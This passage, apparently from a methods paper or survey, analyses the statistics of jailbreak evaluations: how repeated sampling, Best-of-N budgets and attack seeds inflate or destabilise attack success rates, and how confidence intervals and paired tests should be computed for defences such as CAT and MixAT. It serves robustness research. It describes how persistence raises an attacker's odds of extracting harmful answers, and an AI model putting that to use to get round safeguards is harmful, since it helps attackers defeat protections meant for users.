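Repeated-sampling attacks are the simplest to analyse because no try depends on an earlier one. Suppose each try has a probability p of obtaining a harmful answer to a certain request. K independent tries then all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so the probability of at least one success is

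1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If a model has a p = 0.01 chance of giving a harmful answer on each try, the chance of at least one harmful answer in K = 90 tries is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. The same model therefore looks very safe in a test with one try and quite unsafe in a test with 90. Nguyen and colleagues add that 400 tries would raise the chance to about 98%.

The formula applies to a single request. Using the average success rate over a whole request set gives the wrong answer if some requests are harder than others. In each row below, the average chance per try is 1%.

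| Chance of success per try | ASR with 1 try | ASR with 90 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 1% | 60% |
| 2% for half of the requests, 0% for the rest | 1% | 42% |
| 10% for a tenth of the requests, 0% for the rest | 1% | 10% |

Extra tries are wasted on requests that have already succeeded or can never succeed. Calculating the success rate over repeated tries from the average single-try rate therefore always overestimates it when requests differ in difficulty. A single-try success rate is also not enough to predict how well a defence will hold up against a persistent attacker.

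In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction, succeeded on 32% of 50 requests against Vicuna-7B with one answer per request. With five answers per request, the rate was 66%. It should have been about 85% if every answer to every request had a 32% chance of success. Unequal difficulty among the requests would produce this kind of shortfall, though chance may have contributed because each figure comes from one experiment.

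Unequal difficulty also explains why success rates in Best-of-N attacks grow slowly as N increases. The easy requests succeed early, and the remaining ones are increasingly hard. Earlier work described the growth as a power law that changes to faster, exponential growth at large N. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that the power law is only approximate and that the change to exponential growth may come from the limited size of the request sets. This is mathematically plausible because, in a finite set, the hardest request that can still succeed eventually determines how fast the remaining failures disappear.

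The same paper counts altered prompts separately from the answers sampled per prompt, a distinction that a single count of "K tries" can hide. Altered prompts vary in strength, just as requests vary in difficulty. An attacker who samples 90 answers to one prompt may be relying on a weak prompt, while one who samples a single answer to each of 90 prompts doesn't depend on any one of them. If prompts are drawn independently, the second approach succeeds at least as often on average.

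Researchers can also estimate the success rate for N tries without the formula, by storing more answers than they need. If k of M stored answers to a request are harmful, the chance that a random selection of N answers contains at least one harmful one is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 5 harmful answers among 100, a selection of 10 contains at least one with a probability of about 42%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) calculates this for each request and then averages over requests, which avoids the error in the table above. It also points out that the tries must be genuinely different. If an attack sends the same prompt each time to a model with greedy decoding, 100 tries are really one try, apart from rounding differences.

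Neither formula applies to individual rounds of GCG, PAIR or Crescendo, because each round depends on the earlier ones. The first formula could apply to PAIR's 30 conversations, with p as the chance that a whole conversation succeeds on a given request.

### Budget and repetition

Allowing more tries within a run increases the attack's budget, which raises the success rate that researchers are trying to measure. Repeating the whole run leaves that rate unchanged but measures it more precisely. The two are easy to confuse because both may involve sending the same request many times.

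Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama-2-7B, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8. Their strictest judge found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests, compared with none when they sent each request once. They note that the 100 answers form one experiment, not 100 repetitions. The result therefore does not show how much the 50% rate would change with a second set of 100 answers per request.

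A larger budget doesn't necessarily make the result more stable, either. For a hypothetical set of 100 requests, each with a 1% chance of success per try, the last column shows the standard deviation of the success rate over repeated attack runs on the same requests.

| Tries per request in one run | Expected ASR | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0 points |
| 90 | 60% | 4.9 points |
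| 400 | 98% | 1.3 points |

Results vary most between runs at middle budgets, where each request is about as likely to succeed as to fail. At very small or very large budgets, nearly all requests have the same outcome every time. Comparisons between defences often use middle budgets, because attack success rates near 0% or near 100% against both defences would not show which is better.

Papers sometimes combine many runs of an attack into one success rate without drawing much attention to the repetition. Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP on GPT-4-Turbo with branching removed. Because this version sends fewer queries, they ran it 40 times and counted a request as a success if any run succeeded. By this measure it succeeded on 48% of requests, against 84% for ordinary TAP. This is a reasonable way to compare attacks at a similar number of queries, but a single run would probably have scored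 below 48%. The combined figure also doesn't show how much the runs varied, which the individual results could have shown.

The number of answers sampled per prompt can differ even within one table. Zou and colleagues used temperature zero for the ChatGPT and Claude models, but sampled eight answers per prompt from Google's PaLM-2 and counted a success if any was harmful. Suffixes optimised on Vicuna models had success rates of 34% against GPT-3.5 and 32% against PaLM-2. These rates are not directly comparable, because each prompt had eight chances to succeed against PaLM-2.

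Changing the number of answers each attack is allowed can also reverse their ranking. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues on Vicuna-7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 answers per request, while DeepInception scored 32% with one. When they allowed both attacks at most five answers, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The rewriting attack was also cut from five starting points to one, so the number of answers is not the only cause.

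If tries are independent, a thousand stored answers per request can give either one success rate for a budget of 1,000 tries or ten success rates for a budget of 100. The spread of those ten shows how much runs of that size vary. This works only if the researchers keep sampling after a success. An attack that stops at the first harmful answer saves computing time, but it leaves no further answers for estimating how lucky that success was.

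## What a small set of harmful requests can show

If an attack obtains harmful answers to 6 of 40 requests, the ASR is exactly 15% for those requests in that run. Researchers usually want to claim that the attack would succeed on about 15% of all harmful requests of this kind, but 40 requests give only a rough estimate of that broader rate.

### The standard error and three intervals

Let n be the number of requests, k the number of successes, p̂ = k/n the measured ASR, and p the ASR over an endless supply of similar requests. If the n requests are independent draws from that supply, k follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The standard error of p̂ is then

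SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Because p is unknown, researchers estimate the standard error using p̂ instead. For 6 of 40 requests, the estimate is √(0.15 × 0.85/40) = 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many requests.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error with every benchmark score and using p̂ ± 1.96 × SE as a 95% confidence interval. If the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals computed this way should contain p. The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which the average of many independent results approximately follows. For 6 of 40, the interval runs from 3.9% to 26.1%.

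The approximation is poor near 0% and 100%, where success rates tend to fall when defences are good or attacks are strong. With 0 successes in 40, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the test had proved that the attack can never succeed. With one to three successes, the lower limit falls below zero.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks to measure how often the interval contains the true score. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, the result behind the approximation.) With 100 questions and true scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the nominal 95% interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time. The interval is less reliable when the defence is strong and the request set is small. If p is 5% and n is 40, the binomial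 distribution implies that the interval contains p only 87% of the time, mainly because about one in eight tests produce no successes.

The Wilson interval avoids the problem by not relying on the standard error at p̂. It goes through the possible values of p, works out the standard error that each would imply, and keeps the values that lie within 1.96 of their own standard errors from p̂. With z = 1.96, the limits are

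(p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives 7.1% to 29.1% for 6 of 40, and 0% to 8.8% for 0 of 40.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the value of p at which the probability of k or fewer successes is 2.5%, and its lower limit is the value at which the probability of k or more is 2.5%. With no successes in 40, the upper limit solves (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025, which again gives 8.8%. For 6 of 40, the interval is 5.7% to 29.8%, slightly wider than Wilson's. Clopper-Pearson coverage is always at least 95% and usually higher. In the example with p = 5% and n = 40, the interval contains p 98.6% of the time, compared with 95.2% for Wilson.

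Beyer and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson interval to show how little a typical set of requests can establish. With 75 successes in 150 requests, the interval for the success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. The Wilson interval runs from 42.1% to 57.9%, so the choice between the two hardly matters in this case.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all values of p as equally likely. They accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but deliberately give no cut-off. Miller also requires a large number of questions, but one of his examples has 164. They disagree about how many questions are enough, but there is little reason to take a side in a robustness paper with 40 or 100 requests, since the Wilson interval is just as easy to compute.

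The next table gives 95% Wilson intervals for three measured success rates.

| Requests | Standard error at 50% | Measured ASR 0% | Measured ASR 15% | Measured ASR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.9 points | 0–8.8% | 7.1–29.1% | 35.2–64.8% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 0–3.7% | 9.3–23.3% | 40.4–59.6% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 0–1.9% | 10.7–20.6% | 43.1–56.9% |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 0–0.8% | 12.1–18.4% | 45.6–54.4% |

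So a defence that stops every attack on 40 requests may still fail on one similar request in twelve. Beyer and colleagues calculate that even key results of Guan et al., a 2024 paper from a leading AI company, would be inconclusive at the 5% level if they relied only on public request sets.

### What the interval refers to

Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions. The interval for a measured ASR likewise applies to other harmful requests of the same kind, with similar topics, length and wording. It doesn't cover requests in another language or spread over a long conversation, unless the set contains them. The first 40 entries of a list are not a random sample, so the interval depends on the assumption that they resemble one.

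The interval also leaves out variation between training runs, because a run that happens to produce a weak model shifts all 40 results together. It likewise leaves out the randomness of a GCG search that produces one suffix for all the requests. If each request gets its own search, the interval includes that randomness, because it adds to the spread among requests.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from generating different answers to a given question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeating an evaluation on the same requests doesn't measure data noise. Suppose a model with greedy decoding gives harmful answers to the same 20 of 100 finished attack prompts every time. The spread between reruns is zero, but as an estimate for new requests, the 20% rate still has a standard error of 4 percentage points.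 Error bars from five reruns can therefore be much shorter than a binomial interval even though the result generalizes no better to new requests.

Data noise is irrelevant when the prompts tested are the whole population of interest. Wang's example is a driving test with a published list of questions, where a learner only has to know those answers. A company might keep a list of 40 questions that its chatbot must never answer, or check a new model against the jailbreaks that users have already found. If the prompts are fixed and the answers and verdicts are deterministic, an attack that succeeds on 6 of 40 prompts has a success rate of exactly 15%, and no confidence interval is needed. If the attack is random, the only noise is the variation between its runs.

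*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two targets: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. *New Report*, a summary of this work by the US standards agency NIST, points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A paper can choose either target as long as it states which. But a claim that a training method makes models robust is a claim about generalized performance, because attackers write their own requests.

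Testing a random part of a benchmark to estimate the ASR on all of it falls between these cases. The part of the standard error that comes from the choice of requests is multiplied by √(1 − n/N), where n is the number of requests tested and N is the size of the benchmark. With a benchmark of 240 requests, this factor is 0.91 for a sample of 40, which changes little, and 0.41 for a sample of 200.

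### Adding training runs and attack runs

To compare training methods, researchers need to know the variance that the binomial interval leaves out. Miller and Wang both split the variance of a benchmark score into a part from the questions and a part from the answers. The same reasoning applies to training and attack runs.

Suppose researchers train a model with S different seeds, attack each trained model R times, and use the same n requests throughout. The result for one request in one run is the method's true average plus four deviations, which belong to the request, the trained model, the attack run, and whatever is peculiar to that request in that run. Each deviation averages out over the number of times that the experiment draws it independently. The variance of the method's measured ASR is therefore roughly

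V_request/n + V_train/S + V_attack/(S·R) + V_rest/(n·S·R)

- V_request is the variance between requests in their average chance of success.
- V_train is the variance between trained models in their ASR over all similar requests.
- V_attack is the variance between attack runs on one model that comes from luck common to all requests, such as the quality of a shared suffix.
- V_rest is the remaining variance, from separate searches, sampled answers and the judge's verdicts.

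The standard error is the square root of the sum. Each kind of repetition reduces only some of the terms:

| What the researchers add | V_request/n | V_train/S | V_attack/(S·R) | V_rest/(n·S·R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More requests | falls | unchanged | unchanged | falls |
| More training seeds, each model attacked R times | unchanged | falls | falls | falls |
| More attack runs per trained model | unchanged | unchanged | falls | falls |
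| More answers to the same attacked prompts | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | falls in part |

The term V_train/S deserves the most attention in research on defences. If training runs of a method differ with a standard deviation of 5 points, an estimate of the method's performance from one trained model has a standard error of at least 5 points, even with a million requests. The binomial interval from a single run estimates V_request/n and V_rest/n together, but does not include the training and attack terms because their deviations are the same for every request in the run.

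The formula is rough because some requests may be easy against one trained model and hard against another. These differences average out with more requests or more seeds, but not with more attack runs on the same models. A stricter version would include a separate term for them, divided by n·S.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance, and his reasoning also applies to using greedy decoding to remove part of V_rest in tests with harmful requests. Suppose that at temperature 1 the chance of a harmful answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests. The variance between requests is then 1/12 and the average variance of a single answer is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. Now suppose that at temperature zero every request with a chance above one half always succeeds and every other request always fails. The answers to each request no longer vary, but the variance between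 requests rises to 1/4, so the total is unchanged.

The standard error with one answer per request is therefore the same at temperature 0 and temperature 1. At temperature 1, researchers can cut the variance by up to two thirds by sampling more answers per request, which doesn't help at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature can also change the ASR itself, so it makes sense only for researchers who want to know how the model behaves with greedy decoding.

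### Five runs on 100 requests are not 500 trials

When a group attacks the same 100 requests five times, a request that succeeds in one run is likely to succeed in the others, so the later results partly repeat the first. Putting n = 500 into the Wilson formula would wrongly treat all 500 results as independent trials.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. Their correction, the design effect, is

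1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of results per request and ρ is the correlation between two results for the same request. A ρ of 0.6 means that 60% of the variance among single results comes from differences between requests. With five runs, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, and the 500 results are worth 500/3.4, or about 147 independent trials.

At an ASR of 50%, the pooled calculation would give a margin of error of about ±4.4 points, but the correct margin is about ±8.1. More runs on the same 100 requests would narrow it very little. Twenty runs would give the same precision as 161 independent trials, and infinitely many would give the same precision as 167.

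Monteuuis and colleagues make a strong case for taking randomness seriously, but they pool their results in this way. In their appendix, they multiply 1,000 prompts by five attack seeds and compute Wilson intervals with n = 5,000. If ρ were 0.6, those results would be equivalent to about 1,470 independent trials. In the main text, however, they mention an evaluation set of only ten prompts. Five seeds would then give 50 results, equivalent to about 15 independent trials, and at an ASR of 50% the margin of error would grow from 13 points to about 23.

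The pooled interval is too narrow only for the ASR on new requests. For the ASR on a fixed list, it is somewhat too wide, because it includes differences between requests, which stay the same across reruns. A paper that pools should at least state whether its interval applies to the fixed list or to new requests.

To fix this, Miller first averages the results for each request, then computes the standard error from the spread of the n averages. Extra runs still help because they make each average less noisy than a single result, but every request counts only once. This method covers repeated attacks on one trained model. With several training seeds, the V_train term has to be estimated from the differences between the trained models.

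The design effect also applies when the requests resemble each other. Beyer and colleagues describe the prompts in AdvBench as highly repetitive in structure, and ten versions of one question about phishing are not ten independent tests. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on maths problems generated from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from its own template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. The ordinary confidence interval was no wider in the second case, and it contained the true score only about half the time.

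The loss is smaller when the problems have less in common. Qiu also looked at programming tasks from public code repositories, where the correlation within a repository was about 0.04. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. The correlation among harmful requests on one topic could fall anywhere between these examples, depending on whether the target model responds to the topic as a whole or to the wording of each request.

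### Testing both methods on the same requests

If two papers test their models on different requests, the variance of the difference between their success rates is the sum of the two rates' variances. The comparison of methods A and B began with success rates of 5 of 40 and 8 of 40, a difference of 7.5 points. The standard error of that difference is √(0.052² + 0.063²), or 8.2 points, which is larger than the difference itself.

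Testing both models on the same requests usually gives a more precise comparison, because an unusually hard set lowers both success rates, and this effect partly cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other. In Miller's notation, the variance of the difference falls by 2·Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where x_A and x_B are the two models' average results on a request. The covariance is positive when the models tend to fail on the same requests. To calculate this reduction, researchers need each model's result on every request, not just the two overall success rates.

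Suppose an attack succeeds on 20 of 100 requests against model A and on 30 of the same 100 against model B:

| | Succeeded against B | Failed against B |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeded against A** | 17 | 3 |
| **Failed against A** | 13 | 67 |

The two models had the same outcome on 84 requests, which don't help rank them, so McNemar's test uses only the other 16. If the models were equally robust, each of the 16 would be equally likely to favor either model. A split of 13 to 3 or more uneven, in either direction, would then have a probability of 2.1%. A test that ignores the pairing and compares 20% with 30% gives a probability of about 10%, which most researchers would call inconclusive.

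A reader who sees only "20% against 30%" can't tell this result from a much weaker one. If the attack had succeeded against both models on only 6 requests, the requests on which it succeeded against just one model would have split 24 to 14, and McNemar's test would have given a p-value of about 14%.

McNemar's test also requires a minimum difference between two success rates. Even when every disagreement goes the same way, five disagreements give a probability of 2 × 0.5⁵, or 6.3%, and six give 3.1%. A difference of five requests or fewer can therefore never reach the usual 5% threshold. With 40 requests, the difference must be at least 15 percentage points. For 5 of 40 against 8 of 40, the lowest possible probability is 25%, so those figures could not have shown that A was better, however the successes overlapped.

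Papers do not always use paired tests when their design allows them. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) ran the same 100 jailbreak prompts on several models with and without prompt-processing defences, but compared the results with unpaired tests. On Phi-4, one of these defences raised the ASR from 24% to 36%, and the unpaired test gave a p-value of 0.064. If all 100 prompts have a result under both conditions, McNemar's test, which is paired, would give a p-value below 0.05 as long as the defence stopped no more than nine of the 24 original successes. Checking this requires the results for individual prompts, which is a good reason to publish them with every robustness paper.

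Wang compared models in pairs on many capability benchmarks to see how much pairing helps in practice. The variance of a paired difference was usually close to the variance of one model's score, which is about half the variance of an unpaired difference. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing reduced the smallest significant difference from about 11 points to 8. Also averaging over repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4 points. Pairing would help less when comparing defences that fail on different requests, because their results are less correlated.

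Pairing does not reduce the training term, because two methods can share requests but not training runs. The variance of their difference still includes the sum of both methods' V_train/S terms. The released and retrained LAT models in *MIXAT* are supposed to come from the same method, yet even an unpaired test of the gap between their at-least-one rates gives a p-value of about 0.01, which is significant by the usual standard.

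## Experiments that repeat the attack on an unchanged model

When a group attacks the same model several times with the same requests, and chance affects each request independently, the success rates should vary between runs by no more than the binomial formula predicts. A wider spread suggests that something affected many requests in the same run. V_attack represents this shared chance variation.

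### Three runs against three models

*MIXAT* reports the most informative experiment of this kind. The researchers ran five attacks three times each against three versions of Zephyr-7B: the undefended model, the released CAT model and a MixAT model. Every run used the same 40 HarmBench requests. Besides GCG, PAIR and TAP, they used PAP, which rewrites a request with persuasion techniques, and AutoDAN, which evolves fluent prompts with a genetic algorithm. Each cell lists the three runs' success rates in order, in percent.

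| Attack | Undefended | CAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 87.5, 87.5, 90.0 | 40.0, 22.5, 32.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| TAP | 85.0, 85.0, 92.5 | 42.5, 27.5, 47.5 | 0, 2.5, 0 |
| PAIR | 97.5, 90.0, 95.0 | 42.5, 17.5, 5.0 | 0, 2.5, 2.5 |
| AutoDAN | 90.0, 92.5, 90.0 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GCG | 85.0, 92.5, 95.0 | 5.0, 7.5, 5.0 | 12.5, 17.5, 15.0 |
| At least one | 100, 100, 100 | 70.0, 40.0, 55.0 | 12.5, 17.5, 15.0 |

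PAIR succeeded on 17 of the 40 requests in its first run against CAT, on 7 in the next and on 2 in the last. A single run could have made CAT look nearly immune to PAIR or quite vulnerable to it.

The success rates of the three runs average 21.7%, with a standard deviation of 19.1 points. To estimate how much of this variation could be due to chance, we assume that the 40 outcomes in a run are independent, because PAIR searches separately for each request. The standard deviation expected from chance is then largest if every request has the same 21.7% probability of success, which gives √(0.217 × 0.783/40), or 6.5 points. It is smaller if some requests nearly always succeed and others nearly always fail.

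| Attack on CAT | Observed standard deviation | Largest expected from independent luck |
|---|---|---|
| PAP | 8.8 points | 7.4 points |
| TAP | 10.4 | 7.7 |
| PAIR | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| AutoDAN | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| GCG | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| At least one | 15.0 | 7.9 |

By a chi-squared test, independent chance would spread PAIR's three results this widely about once in 5,000 times. PAIR on CAT is the most extreme of the 15 attack and model combinations, but correcting for that raises the probability only to about 1 in 350. The at-least-one rate also varies more than independent chance would predict (p = 0.03), partly because it includes PAIR's results. PAP and TAP exceed their limits by amounts that chance easily explains.

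Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. For PAIR, the 95% interval for the standard deviation starts at about 10 points and has no useful upper limit. The evidence for some shared factor is therefore strong, but the size of that factor's effect is very uncertain.

### What could have moved a whole run

*MIXAT* attributes the pattern to CAT's intermediate robustness, because randomness has little effect when attacks nearly always fail or nearly always succeed. This explanation is correct but incomplete, since the 6.5-point limit already accounts for the intermediate success rate. Something must also have made many requests succeed or fail together.

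A change in attack strength that affects every request in a run is easier to see when the success rate is middling. If the attacker happens to be stronger in one run, and this multiplies the odds of success on every request by 2.7, a request with a 20% chance of success rises to 40%, but one with a 1% chance rises only to just under 3%, and one with a 95% chance to 98%. PAIR's strength could therefore have varied just as much against the undefended model and the MixAT model without much effect on the results in the table.

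The paper doesn't identify the shared factor. Between the second and third runs, PAIR fell from 7 successes to 2 while TAP rose from 11 to 19. A change in the judge or in the CAT model's settings would probably have moved both in the same direction, so if each numbered run used one setup for all its attacks, the cause more likely lies in PAIR itself.

One possible explanation is a reused random seed. If the program resets its random number generator before each request, all 40 searches draw the same random numbers, so one unlucky sequence can weaken them all. The attacker model might also have differed between runs, for example in its version or numerical precision. Or it might have written many replies in a format the program couldn't read, leaving fewer usable attempts. Logs of the attacker's prompts and the outcome of each request would help distinguish these explanations.

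The variation doesn't threaten the paper's main claim about these two defended models. CAT's lowest at-least-one rate, 40%, is still far above MixAT's highest, 17.5%. But it does affect CAT's position among the other defences. The main comparison uses the first run, in which CAT scored 70%, and so places it behind a version of LAT that scored 52.5%. With the second run, CAT would have come out ahead. (The main comparison also includes direct requests and human-written jailbreaks, but these succeeded on so few requests against CAT that they could not have closed the gap.)

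### Forty requests or 240

The same paper tested whether its 40 requests represent the full HarmBench test set. The researchers attacked the three models again on all 240 requests that don't involve copyright, leaving out GCG because of its cost. They concluded that the small set is a good proxy for the full one. For CAT, the three repeated runs allow a further comparison:

| Attack on CAT | 40 requests, first run | 40 requests, average of three runs | 240 requests, one run |
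|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 40.0% | 31.7% | 38.3% |
| TAP | 42.5% | 39.2% | 38.3% |
| PAIR | 42.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| AutoDAN | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| At least one | 70.0% | 55.0% | 56.2% |

The three-run average for at least one success includes GCG, which can have added at most about 4 points to it.

PAIR's success rate halves between the first column and the last, probably because the first run was unusually successful. The first 40 requests don't seem to be unusually easy, since the average over three runs on them (middle column) almost equals the rate on all 240.

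The close agreement may be partly due to chance. If PAIR's strength varies as much as the three small runs suggest, another run on the 240 requests could have given a quite different figure.

For MixAT, the at-least-one rate was 0% on the small set and 6.7%, or 16 requests, on the full set. The two figures are compatible, since a true rate of 6.7% would produce no successes in 40 requests about 6% of the time. But a reader who saw only the zero would think MixAT was immune to these attacks. Leaving out GCG also matters more for MixAT than for CAT, because GCG was the most successful attack on MixAT.

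The small set is a good proxy for these three models because their at-least-one rates on the full set are so far apart (100%, 56% and 7%) that almost any sample would rank them correctly. This result doesn't show that the small set would correctly rank two defences that are 10 or 20 points apart.

Changing the kind of request can affect success rates much more than repeating the attack. *MIXAT* also reports results for four of the tests (direct requests, PAP, TAP and PAIR) on 40 harmful requests that accompany XSTest. On HarmBench, at least one attack succeeded for 70% of requests against both R2D2 and the released CAT model. On the XSTest requests, the rate was 95% for R2D2 and 35% for CAT. PAIR's success rate rose from 7.5% to 87.5% against R2D2 and fell from 42.5% to zero against CAT. *MIXAT* describes the general trends on the two sets as similar, which is true of the undefended model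 and of MixAT but not of R2D2 and CAT. Given PAIR's instability on CAT, the fall could be run-to-run variation, but the rise for R2D2 is far larger than any difference between repeated runs in the paper.

### Four attacks with five seeds

Monteuuis and colleagues ran four attacks, Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, with five seeds each on requests from JailbreakBench. They targeted five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and judged the results with two sizes of Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Best-of-N could try up to 10,000 altered prompts per request.

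For most combinations of attack, target and judge, the success rate varied by at most 20 points between seeds. The exception was Best-of-N with the larger judge, where the gap reached 50 points. The combinations ranked in the same order with every seed. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that papers need not report the attack seed when they only rank attacks, but should average over at least three seeds when the success rate itself matters.

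The researchers give two sizes for the request set, and how to read these spreads depends on which is right. They partly explain the 50-point gap by the set having only ten prompts, but they give the number as 1,000 in their appendix. Ten is more believable, because JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful requests and nearly all the percentages in the text are even numbers, as they would be if each summarised 50 results (ten requests and five seeds).

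With ten requests, a gap of 20 points is a difference of two requests. If each request had an independent 80% chance of success, the best and worst of five runs would typically differ by nearly 30 points. The 50-point gap is not very surprising either, since a gap at least that large would occur about one time in four if each request had a 50% chance. With 1,000 requests, chance alone would typically separate the best and worst of five runs by only 3 or 4 points, so a 20-point gap would be clear evidence of a shared factor. Ten requests are too few to tell whether there was one.

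The finding that PAIR and TAP are less sensitive to the seed than Best-of-N seems to conflict with PAIR's behaviour on CAT, but much of the difference comes from the models attacked. Monteuuis and colleagues attacked ordinary chat models, which they describe as having limited safety training, and PAIR's success rate reached 96%. PAIR was also stable on the undefended model in *MIXAT*. Neither result suggests that PAIR will be stable on a defended model that it can sometimes break. The stable ranking of attacks was also measured on undefended models, so it may not carry over to comparisons between defences, where the gaps are often smaller.

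The paper's best-known figures use a different measure, proposed by Monteuuis and colleagues, which counts an attack as successful only if the judge returns a harmful verdict k times out of k. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 points when they raised k from 1 to 10, and they say the ordinary rate is inflated by that amount. But a stricter requirement can only lower the rate, since every request that passes ten checks has also passed the first. An answer that the judge labels harmful 95% of the time passes all ten checks only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The fall therefore shows that some verdicts vary, but it doesn't show that a single verdict overstates the average.

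The paper also gives opposite accounts of how the judge's temperature affects success rates. According to its introduction, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 inflates the single-verdict success rate by up to 54 points. But according to its results section, the same change lowers success rates by 15 to 54 points, and the largest drop is Crescendo's, from 86% to 32% with k = 10. The drop makes sense, because a more random judge less often gives the same verdict ten times. The 54-point figure therefore doesn't show that a higher judge temperature inflates the single-verdict success rate.

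When the search accepted a prompt only after ten consecutive harmful verdicts, the share of requests on which the attack later succeeded ten times out of ten rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. This is useful for an attacker who wants reliable prompts, but it compares two different attacks rather than repeated runs of the same attack.

### The same success rate on different requests

Two runs can have the same success rate and still succeed on different requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured this in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, which studies whether several safeguards around one model fail on the same requests. Some requests are easier than others, so even unrelated safeguards will partly fail together. As a baseline, they attacked the undefended model three times and compared the lists of successes.

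The researchers ran a genetic search in the style of AutoDAN on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The attack succeeded about 74% of the time on Vicuna-7B. The average correlation between the outcomes of two runs was 0.62 (0.66, 0.64 and 0.56 for the three pairs of runs). When the judge labeled the same answers again, the correlation between its first and second labels was 0.93, so most of the disagreement between runs came from the attack rather than the judge.

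At a success rate of 74%, a correlation of 0.62 means that about 15 of the 100 requests change outcome from one run to the next. About seven change from failure to success and a similar number change from success to failure, so the overall rate may barely move. If the changes are independent, the standard deviation of the success rate between runs is about 2.7 points.

Results were less stable for Llama-2-7B, which refuses more readily. The attack succeeded on about 15 of 100 requests, and the three correlations were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. At the average correlation of 0.30, about 41% of the requests that succeed in one run would succeed again in another, compared with about 90% for Vicuna. Two runs together would succeed at least once on about 24% of requests, against 15% for a single run. A defended model with a low attack success rate may therefore have many more weaknesses than one run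 reveals.

| | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | about 74% | about 15% |
| Average correlation between runs | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Requests that change outcome between two runs | about 15 in 100 | about 18 in 100 |
| Chance that a success repeats | about 90% | about 41% |

A safeguard that uses randomness can make outcomes less repeatable. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked Vicuna behind a defence that sends several randomly altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote. The success rate fell only to 65%, but the correlation between runs fell to 0.42, so about 26 of 100 requests would have a different outcome from one run to the next.

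The study also shows that two runs can mislead. After two runs on Llama-2, the baseline correlation was 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. If the researchers had stopped there, they would have concluded that no two safeguards failed together more than the baseline predicts. A third run lowered the baseline to 0.30 and put eight pairs above it. None of the eight exceeded it by much compared with the disagreement between runs, so the experiment couldn't answer the question for this model.

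Alotaibi and Ahmed treat three runs on 100 requests as 300 independent attempts when they calculate confidence intervals for their success rates. This gives a 95% interval of 69% to 79% for undefended Vicuna. But they report a correlation of 0.62 between runs on the same request, so the 300 attempts carry only about as much information as 134 independent ones. Accounting for this increases the margin of error for new requests of the same kind from about 5 percentage points to more than 7.

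### Repeated runs of GCG and other small spreads

GCG's results varied little between runs in *MIXAT*. *From Detection to Refusal* reports similarly small spreads from running GCG with five seeds on 100 prompts for each of six models. The table converts its safety rates into attack success rates and adds the limit on the spread if chance affected each prompt independently.

| Original model | Average ASR | Observed standard deviation | Largest expected from independent luck |
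|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 19.8% | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |
| Llama 2 | 44.2% | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Mistral | 55.2% | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Guanaco | 87.0% | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 70.6% | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 | 44.4% | 2.7 | 5.0 |

None of the six spreads exceeds its limit, even though four of the models have mid-range success rates, so a mid-range rate alone evidently does not produce a spread like PAIR's on CAT.

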